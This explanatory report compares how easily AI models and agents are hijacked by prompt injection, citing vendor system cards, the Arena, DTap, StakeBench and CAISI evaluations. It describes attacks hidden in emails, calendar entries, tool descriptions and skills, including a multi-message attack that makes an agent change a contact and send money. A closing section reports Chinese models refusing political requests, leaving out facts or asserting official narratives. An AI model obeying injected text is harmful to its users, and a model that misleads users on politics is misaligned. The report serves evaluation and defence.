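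Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. According to the summary, however, the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. In tests of coding and screen operation, it also refused malicious requests from users least often of the models Anthropic compared, though this is a separate matter from hijacking. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the company's cheaper line also improved with Claude Haiku 5.5.

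OpenAI published its own figures for GPT-5.6 in an August 2026 update to its system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in content that agents processed succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. When OpenAI's automated attacker sent its attacks directly in the chat, Sol failed about 0.05% of the time. Sol's rate for hidden attacks is close to the 3.1% that Anthropic measured for a single attempt, but the attacks were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

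OpenAI had disclosed less about the previous model. According to VentureBeat, the card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. GPT-5.4 had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat warns against comparing this result with Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser, because OpenAI tested known attacks while Anthropic's figure comes from attackers who adapted.

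### Does a more capable model resist better?

A more capable model might be better at recognizing that an instruction in a web page didn't come from its user, but it might also be better at following any instruction it reads. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates in the Arena with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They found a weak tendency for attacks to succeed less often against higher-scoring models (r = −0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect negative one). With only 13 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of this size (p = 0.3). The data can't rule out a moderate effect either, because a sample this small would need a correlation of about 0.55 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance.

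Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models: 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more resistant than Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

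In the re-test, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The older model was at a disadvantage because 344 of the attacks had already succeeded against it. But even if all 344 worked again, excluding them would lower its rate only to about 37%. Gemini 3 Pro does seem more resistant, but its improved abilities may not be the reason, since Google could also have changed its safety training.

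The newer results make it harder to see a rule even within model families, because rankings change from test to test. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, is the most resistant of them in Anthropic's comparison but the least resistant, by a small margin, in OpenAI's tests. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the replayed Arena attacks, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts, compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5. In the browser test without safeguards, however, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and only 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5.

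Giving a model time to reason doesn't have a consistent effect either. Kimi K2 followed 30% of the re-tested attacks when it reasoned and 35% when it didn't. For Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the attack success rate in coding tasks from 17.4% to 7.0%, but the rate in browser tasks rose from 17.8% to 31.5%.

### Why other tests find far higher rates

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal, across 14 domains of work, such as finance, coding and customer service. Indirect injections succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with ADK, Google's kit for making agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the most resistant agent overall, with a rate of just over 25%. Both figures are for all 14 domains combined.

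The benchmark differs from the Arena mainly in which attacks it counts. Chen and colleagues had an automated attacker search for a working attack for each malicious goal, improve it against a stand-in agent and pass it to human reviewers. Only the finished attacks went into the benchmark, whereas the Arena's rates include every failed draft. When Gray Swan re-tested models for the Arena using only attacks that had already succeeded on some model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 8.5% to 45% and Opus 4.5's from 0.5% to 2.5%. On another Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

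Chen and colleagues also let the attacker tamper with the descriptions of an agent's tools and with skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Injections in these two places succeeded more often than those in ordinary content such as emails and web pages. The attacker could also spread an attack over several messages. In one example, entries in an email, a chat message and a calendar combined to make the agent change a contact's details and then send that contact money. Each entry looked harmless on its own, so a model that had learned to recognise typical attacks would have had little to notice.

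Agents built with Google's and OpenAI's kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it. Chen and colleagues think this happens because these agents request several tool calls at once, before the model has considered what each would do. A test that reads only the final answer would record a refusal, even though the simulated accounts show that the attack succeeded.

StakeBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, covers only online shopping. They paired two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 3,168 attacked runs, 1,872 used indirect injection. The attacker could write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can, such as a product review, a rating or a listing.

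| Agent | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 41.67% | 68.59% |
| BrowserUse | 52.99% | 53.85% |

Changing the model shifted the result by 27 points in one agent and less than one point in the other, so these results describe whole systems rather than models. They are also harder to explain than those of Chen and colleagues, because the attacks were fixed templates that nobody had tuned to the models under test. The researchers did remove some weak attacks by testing candidate templates on two other models and discarding many of them. An attack could also count as a success without being concealed from the user. A language model judged which attacks succeeded, but it agreed with human judges about 91% of the time, so judging errors can't account for most of the gap.

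Shopping itself probably explains much of the difference. A shopping agent is supposed to let reviews influence what it buys, and some of the attacks exploited this. When a review pushed a product of the same type as the one the user wanted, the attack succeeded 71% of the time with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. When the product was of a different type, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. Wang and colleagues point out that a user steered to a rival product may still get an acceptable one, and that the seller who lost the sale bears the harm. The Arena's harmful actions also resembled the agent's task, but they were always clearly against the user's wishes, which should make them easier for a model to reject.

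Chen and colleagues found lower hijacking rates in shopping, travel and payment services than in email, messaging and calendars, and they suggest that agents are more careful where money is involved. Their finding is hard to reconcile with StakeBench's unless the choice of attacks matters more than the type of service. Running the same attacks through both tests would settle whether it does.

Another StakeBench experiment suggests that these rates understate the risk for better agents. In the purchase scenario, attacks on BrowserUse succeeded 70.8% of the time when the agent started from the shop's home page and 97.2% when it started at the injected text. Wang and colleagues reviewed the runs and attributed the difference mainly to agents getting lost or stuck before they reached the attack.

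## Are models from some countries easier to hijack than others?

Some Chinese models have proved much easier to hijack than the best American ones, but the differences among American models are just as large. The main tests compare models from only these two countries, and they rarely separate the effect of a model's origin from other things that affect its score.

The best-known comparison is a US government evaluation that CAISI published in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models. Even so, agents built on it followed malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task 12 times as often, on average, as agents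 built on what NIST calls "frontier" American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent out users' login credentials.

### What "12 times" means

A ratio like this depends heavily on the smaller of the two rates behind it. Press reports on the full evaluation give rates for two of the attacker's tasks. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out one-time codes for two-factor login in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

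The second pair of rates gives a ratio of about nine, but the first gives no ratio because GPT-5's rate was zero. If GPT-5 had sent the emails in 1% of cases, V3.1 would have been 48 times as likely to send them. If the rate had been 2%, V3.1 would have been 24 times as likely. That one-point difference would matter little to someone using GPT-5, but it would halve the ratio.

Small rates are also hard to measure precisely. If, for illustration, the 4% came from four successes in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 9.8%. Even if R1's 37% were exact, R1 could then be from four to 23 times as likely as the US models to obey malicious instructions.

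The average ratio also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose attacks hijack the American models 1% of the time on one task and 9% on another, and a DeepSeek model 30% and 40% of the time. Dividing one average by the other (35% by 5%) gives a ratio of 7, while averaging the ratios for the two tasks (30 and about 4.4) gives about 17. NIST didn't explain in its announcement which method CAISI used. Very low American rates may have pushed the figure up. In the published rates, R1 was about nine times as likely as the US models to give away two-factor codes, yet R1-0528, which CAISI found more secure than R1, had an average ratio of 12, so the American rates on other tasks may well have been closer to zero.

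NIST also doesn't name the American models it counts as "frontier" in this comparison. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are the obvious candidates, because GPT-5-mini is a smaller model and gpt-oss is an open-weight one. Including GPT-5-mini or gpt-oss could change the ratio considerably.

R1 went along with attempts to steal two-factor codes 33 percentage points more often than the US models did, and Ticong reports comparable gaps for phishing and malicious software. The evaluation also tested jailbreaking, a separate weakness that is easy to confuse with hijacking because NIST lists the two results one after the other. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

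All seven models are now out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced theirs several times, and DeepSeek has released V4. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, but that evaluation covers capability and cost, not hijacking. The 12-times figure describes models from 2025 and doesn't show how a current DeepSeek agent would behave.

### GLM-5.2 and HijackEval

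Nine months after the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI published a better result for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the model in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two hijacking tests from HijackEval, a private benchmark that CAISI built. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI inserts attacks into this material and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task in part or in full.

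The first test used 31 attacks publicly available online. CAISI paired four attacker tasks with three routes (email, calendar event and document) to make 12 combinations. For each model and combination, it tried the attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured the most successful one on a separate set. This imitates an attacker who tries several options before choosing one.

Using separate scenarios also keeps luck from inflating the result. Suppose all 31 attacks really work 10% of the time and a tester tries each on the same 20 scenarios. There is about a 75% chance that at least one attack will succeed in five or more scenarios and so appear to work at least 25% of the time. On new scenarios, that attack's success rate would tend to fall back towards 10%.

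None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. That is a good result, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist attacks written for it. CAISI had already found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet that a model rarely hijacked by known attacks can still be vulnerable to tailored ones. Z.ai could also have trained GLM-5.2 on the same public attacks, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did because the company published no agent-security results of its own.

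In the second, adaptive test, CAISI's software generated a series of candidate attacks tailored to the model, and CAISI tracked the success rate of the best one so far. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more candidates than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. CAISI's security and safeguard tests included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from China, and GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus from the United States.

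This second result is more relevant to a determined attacker, but it is based on less evidence. CAISI ran the adaptive test on only one attacker task and one route, with five independent runs. Success rates can differ greatly between attacker tasks, and Sakib and colleagues found that moving an injection often reversed the order of two models. A different task or route might therefore have produced a different ranking. The result also depends on CAISI's attack software, which may be better at finding weaknesses in some models than in others. CAISI itself calls GLM-5.2 "probably" more robust than other open-weight models in one place and "potentially" more robust in another.

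GLM-5.2 did less well when the user asked for something harmful. It refused most overtly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required developing working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. A model can therefore be fairly good at ignoring an outsider's instructions and still be willing to help a user attack someone else.

### The Arena results by country

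The American models that CAISI used for comparison all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition described earlier, tested models from six American and three Chinese developers, so it gives a better idea of how much models vary within each country.

A rough measure of how widely people broke a model is the number of attacks Gray Swan kept for its re-test (at most nine per scenario) divided by the number of scenarios it faced. This partly adjusts for the three models that did not face the eight screen scenarios. The table leaves out GPT-5.1, which joined partway through.

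| Developers | Weights | Models | Attacks kept per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI (US) | Closed | Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 | 1.1 to 4.0 |
| xAI, Amazon and Google (US) | Closed | Grok 4; Nova 2 Lite and Nova 1 Premier; Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4 to 8.4 |
| Meta (US) | Open | SecAlign 70B | 6.6 |
| Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek (China) | Open | Kimi K2 Thinking; Qwen3 VL 235B; DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4 to 7.7 |

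The Claude models and GPT-5 did best, and all three Chinese models did clearly worse. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result, and the models from Amazon and Meta scored within or very close to the range of the Chinese models. The limit of nine attacks may make the weaker models look more alike than they are, so small differences among them mean little.

When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran the selected attacks on every model, the two easiest to hijack were Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, at 53%, and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, at 51%. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed injected instructions in 45% of cases and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in 30%. Choosing an American model from this list therefore didn't guarantee more resistance than Kimi, which is Chinese.

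In the Arena competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) as against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). This ratio between two American models is larger than the one CAISI reported between DeepSeek and the US frontier models. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, and the Arena ratio also has a small denominator. But models from the same country can differ this much, so a ratio of this size isn't in itself evidence of a difference between countries.

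Some of the companies whose models did well helped create the competition. Anthropic proposed it and advised on its design, and Gray Swan developed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Dziemian and colleagues list no Chinese developer among the collaborators. The American companies' involvement could have favoured their models, for instance if the scenarios resembled what they already used in training. But Amazon and Meta were also involved, and their models did poorly. Participants also couldn't see which company's model they were attacking.

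A smaller, more recent test also had mixed results. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)*, a leaderboard from May 2026, lists attack success rates on 50 cases.

| Model | Developer's country | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | China | 50% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | US | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 0% |

GLM-5, a Chinese model, did worst, while Kimi K2.5, also Chinese, came second to Claude. With 50 cases, chance could explain the eight-case gap between GLM-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, but it is less likely to explain Kimi K2.5's 11-case lead over GPT-5.3-Codex. The leaderboard gives few details about the test method, so it is weak evidence for any exact ranking. Still, GLM-5's rate was 50%, while GLM-5.2, a later model in the same series, resisted all of CAISI's public attacks, which suggests that a developer's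 record can change from one model to the next.

### What could explain the gap

If Chinese models do worse on average in hijacking tests, the cause must be something their developers do differently or something about the tests, because a model's country of origin can't directly affect how it processes an email.

The difference in safeguards is the easiest to identify. In the July 2026 tests, CAISI ran the American closed models with the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers get. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without adding any, because that is how they would run if someone downloaded them to their own computers. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between a commercial service and a model it will host without further protection, but not as a test of the models themselves, since the company could put a filter around GLM-5.2 as well.

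Safeguards can greatly change the ratio between two models' attack success rates, even when the rates are tiny. In Anthropic's coding test, described earlier, filters reduced the rate against Claude Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, which would roughly triple the ratio of another model's rate to Claude's. But safeguards can't account for the whole gap, because the Claude models and GPT-5 still did much better than the Chinese models in the Arena, where Gray Swan had asked providers to switch off their filters.

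The effect of safeguards on the 2025 evaluation is harder to judge. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the model weights locally. This was possible for DeepSeek's models but not for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose developers don't release the weights. NIST's announcement doesn't describe which safeguards were active around those two models. For the 2026 assessment, CAISI notes that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially on security. Someone who uses DeepSeek's website may have more protection than CAISI's results suggest, or less if the company has changed the model's settings.

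Open weights could make hijacking easier because attackers can study a copy of the model and refine an attack without a provider noticing. That didn't cause the results in the Arena, where participants attacked every model through the same web interface without knowing which one they faced. CAISI also warns that people who host an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. This matters much more for misuse than for hijacking, because the person running the agent has no reason to weaken it and the attacker can't alter it through an email.

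Open weights can also help defenders. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek's R1 into a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Ticong reports that Huawei claims it blocks nearly all common threats and better resists jailbreaks. The developer's own claim doesn't establish that the model resists injected instructions, but an outside group could also retrain an open-weight model to resist them.

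The effect of open weights is hard to separate from that of country because the two almost always go together in these tests. The open-weight models that CAISI names in its security tests of July 2026 are all Chinese, and the closed ones are all American. The two groups also have different safeguards. Country, open weights or safeguards could therefore explain CAISI's result equally well.

Meta's SecAlign 70B, the only open-weight American model in the Arena, performed about as well as the Chinese models. This is some evidence that country matters less than whatever else open-weight models have in common. But one model can't settle the question, and this one is unusual because it was trained with SecAlign, a method meant to make models resist prompt injection. CAISI's 2025 evaluation included a second American open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose individual hijacking rates would be more direct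 evidence than a combined ratio for "frontier" models.

Age explains some differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the selected Arena attacks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so comparing an old model from one country with a new one from another could mislead. But age doesn't explain CAISI's findings well. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the 2025 evaluation, although V3.1 was the latest. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Claude Opus 4.6, one of the American models in CAISI's security and safeguard tests.

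A gap in general ability does not seem to be the reason either. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, but capability and resistance to hijacking were only weakly related in the Arena.

This leaves differences in training as the explanation, which Dziemian and colleagues consider more important than capability. A developer that trains a model on many injected instructions and rewards it for ignoring them should get a more resistant model. This could explain the large differences among American companies' models as well as the gap between the countries.

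There is little direct evidence of how much of this training Chinese companies do. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese AI companies withhold details of their internal safety tests. Cybernews' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that experts consider China's system for testing AI safety less mature than America's. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by two weeks for extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

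None of this shows how much effort a company put into resisting injections in particular, because a company can train a model thoroughly and publish nothing about it. General spending on safety doesn't seem to be enough to prevent hijacking, since Google and Amazon have plenty of resources and their models were among the easiest to hijack.

Unequal access to attack data may also be widening the gap. Gray Swan gave the companies that took part in the Arena the complete attack data on their own models and on the open-weight ones, and it gave the American and British government institutes the full dataset. For everyone else, it published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but failed against every closed model. It also offers to test models on the full benchmark on request. A Chinese developer that relied on the public data would therefore train against weaker attacks than its American competitors.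 Nobody has shown that this affected any later model, but it could create a difference between countries even if their developers were equally skilled and concerned.

### Newer models and other countries

Recent government work on Chinese models has concentrated on what attackers could do with them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model at the time. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers how well the model develops exploits and attacks a simulated company network, but it doesn't cover hijacking. The title of CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 doesn't mention hijacking either, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, describes it as an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities.

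Such tests measure whether a user could get the model to attack someone, while hijacking tests measure whether an outsider could turn the model against its user. The results are still relevant to hijacking because an agent that can break into networks could do more damage if an attacker hijacked it. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, and it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts.

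CAISI used DeepSeek V4 as a comparison model in its security tests of GLM-5.2. But CAISI's two evaluations, the Arena and the LivePI leaderboard include only American and Chinese models, which leaves out Mistral, the best-known French developer. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that a government other than America's can take part in this kind of testing. European buyers still have no comparable results for judging whether a European model is harder to hijack.

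### The US government's reading

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew broad conclusions from the DeepSeek evaluation. In NIST's announcement, he said it made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He said DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." He described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", a phrase that South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) also attributes to the evaluation itself.

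The government was open about its purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI is also responsible for assessing the capabilities of "adversary" systems, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

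A political purpose can influence what an agency measures and how officials describe the result, even when the measurement is correct. The choice of comparison matters most here, because CAISI chose its American models from two companies that turned out to have the most resistant models in the Arena. The evaluation supports the claim that DeepSeek's 2025 models were much easier to hijack than those companies' leading models, but not a claim about American AI in general, because it didn't include Google, Amazon or Meta. Because CAISI has a mandate to examine Chinese models, a weak Chinese model is also likely to get its own government report, while a weak American one may not.

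It is also questionable whether this weakness shows that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, as Lutnick infers. An agent that follows injected instructions is at risk from anyone who can put text in front of it, including criminals with no connection to China. A Chinese company using DeepSeek faces the same risk as an American one. NIST doesn't claim that DeepSeek left the weakness in deliberately. There may be other reasons to worry about relying on a rival country's software, but a hijacking rate isn't evidence for them.

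Lutnick also sounds much more certain than the evaluation does. Cybernews notes that a disclaimer in the full report calls the results preliminary, limits them to specific domains and warns against treating them as a definitive assessment of any model. Cybernews also questions the finding that DeepSeek cost more to use, because CAISI compared the very large V3.1 with only one American model, the much smaller GPT-5-mini. CAISI says in the report that it compared their costs because the two models performed at a similar level.

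The case for CAISI's comparison is stronger than Lutnick's remarks might suggest. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so people building agents on them needed to know how easily attackers could hijack those agents. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were realistic alternatives, and a developer choosing between GPT-5 and V3.1 would want to know about a gap of 48 percentage points in phishing, whatever the government hoped to achieve by publishing it.

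CAISI has since published two findings favorable to Chinese models, which it would have had little reason to do if it were simply producing bad news about them. Its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro compared the model with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met CAISI's rule for similar ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also says that it committed to its set of capability benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. Two months later, it reported that no public attack had hijacked GLM-5.2.

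Outsiders still cannot verify much of the hijacking evidence because HijackEval is private. This makes it harder for developers to train against the test, but it also prevents anyone else from repeating it. CAISI does publish how it configured the safeguards, so readers can see that the comparison between GLM-5.2 and the American models is partly between a model without safeguards and a service with them.

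## Do models repeat official narratives?

Chinese models repeat their government's claims more often than American models do, especially when people ask in Chinese. When NIST announced the DeepSeek hijacking results in September 2025, it also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the American models did. American models have a related weakness, since they tend to describe a government more favourably when asked in the language of a country that restricts its press. The studies behind these findings measured different things, because a model can mishandle a political question in several ways.

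### Refusal, omission and assertion

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, in 100 separate conversations per model. They found that models sometimes refused to answer, left out important facts or made false claims. Some refusals were apologies that an AI assistant could only provide objective information. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully but didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. A Chinese model also described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

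Even a false answer to a political question may not repeat an official narrative. No government claims, for example, that Liu was a Japanese scientist. *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, a research post on getting models to reveal what they conceal, quotes a clearer example, in which Qwen3 30B A3B, an Alibaba model, calls the "Uighur issue" in Xinjiang "an outright lie" by people who want to curb China's development.

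A model can also refuse often without often giving false answers. When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no non-Chinese model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Yet only 8% of BaiChuan's responses were completely inaccurate, within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Pan and Xu counted a response as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer, so these figures include omissions and ordinary mistakes as well as propaganda. Seven of the nine models dated from 2023, and the newest from 2025.

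A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but someone unfamiliar with the subject may not notice an omission or a false claim.

### CAISI's alignment score

CAISI's test mainly measures whether models assert official narratives. Its dataset contains questions and "narrative flags", and the CCP alignment score is the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answers agree with. For example, an answer that agreed with one of a question's four talking points would score 25%.

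Neither NIST's announcement nor CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking specifies who wrote the questions and talking points, or whether people or a language model graded the answers. The Kimi evaluation refers readers to the full DeepSeek report for the method. These details matter because the writers decide which claims count as misleading, and some government positions are contested judgements rather than checkable claims. A grader also has to decide whether an answer that describes Beijing's view alongside others counts as agreeing with it.

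CAISI treats the score as a measure of censorship and calls models with high scores "highly censored". But a model that refused every question wouldn't agree with any talking points. Unless CAISI counts refusals in some other way, a low score doesn't show that a model discusses Chinese politics freely.

The September 2025 result depended heavily on language. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1 was therefore about twice as likely as the American models to repeat the talking points in English, and four to six times as likely in Chinese. The overall ratio of four is too high for people who use V3.1 in English, where the difference is two or three percentage points.

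In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions and flags since September and warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, so Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 12% don't show that Kimi was worse. On the new set, Kimi agreed with about as many talking points as DeepSeek's R1-0528 in Chinese but fewer in English.

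CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 focused on other subjects, so the evidence on whether 2026 models repeat official narratives comes from researchers outside the US government.

### Tests on 2026 models

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports a test by CEIAS, a Bratislava institute that studies Asia. In April 2026, a CEIAS researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. The questions ranged from national cuisine to political opposition, and most had nothing to do with China. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 according to how far unnecessary material about China had displaced discussion of the country in question.

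When the researcher asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia viewed the international order, the answer began with Australia and then turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party's leadership. Outside the questions on Taiwan, just under 10% of the English answers scored 2 or 3, meaning that China had substantially or almost completely taken over the answer. The topic mattered much more than the country. Questions about food and geography usually got normal answers, while questions about human rights or foreign policy often did not. On the ten most sensitive topics, the shares of answers scoring 2 or 3 were:

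| Model | Developer | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 8% | 62% |

Testing GLM-5 only in English would make it look almost free of the problem. Qwen's rate was a steady 14%, but it gave a politically slanted answer 97.5% of the time when asked about Taiwan itself. When asked about Taiwanese food, it began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

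These rates aren't comparable to CAISI's, because CEIAS measured whether China dominated the answer, not whether it was false. CEIAS also included no American or European model for comparison, and it asked each model each question only once in each language. It sent the questions through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies that may add their own instructions. The figures therefore describe what an OpenRouter customer would have received in April, and the same models could behave differently elsewhere.

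A different experiment does not require comparing models with each other. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign country or a fictional place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, which general caution about politics would not explain.

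Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request merely expressed an opinion or would help people organise. The Chinese models refused the organising requests more often, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research found the same priority among censors of Chinese social media, who tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than the censors and also refused some criticism that had no organising purpose. When Liu and colleagues compared overall refusal rates by country of origin, the result depended on which models they included, so the experiments within each model are better evidence.

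### Other governments' narratives

CAISI scores models only on Chinese talking points. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 25* notes that the AI Action Plan specifically requires tests for "alignment with CCP talking points and censorship". Research that covers other governments mostly measures whether a model speaks well of them, rather than whether it repeats false claims.

The broadest evidence comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They asked OpenAI and Anthropic models about 37 countries, each home to more than 70% of the speakers of its language. They asked every question in both that language and English, then had a language model judge which answer was more favorable to the country's government and institutions. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favorable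 one.

Nine research assistants confirmed part of this result by comparing pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to the same prompt in English, after the researchers had translated both answers into the same language. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. For questions on other subjects, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance.

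The models in the paper are old, but Messing, one of its authors, has since repeated the main studies on current models and found the same pattern. He also compared nine current models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. Spot checks of its English answers found party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". This is the most recent evidence on a leading Chinese model, but it measures favourable language rather than false claims.

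The method doesn't work well for the United States, because too many countries share English, which is also the main language of comparison. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, and judged how positively each model portrayed them. The portrayals differed by the model's region and by the language of the prompt, and American models also differed among themselves on progressive values. But a flattering or hostile portrayal can be accurate, so this test doesn't show whether a Russian model repeats Moscow's claims about Ukraine or an American model repeats Washington's claims.

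*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the model's developers filtered their Russian-language training data to remove propaganda, partly because a French government agency had exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material across Europe. The filtering was a precaution and doesn't show how often an unfiltered model would repeat the material.

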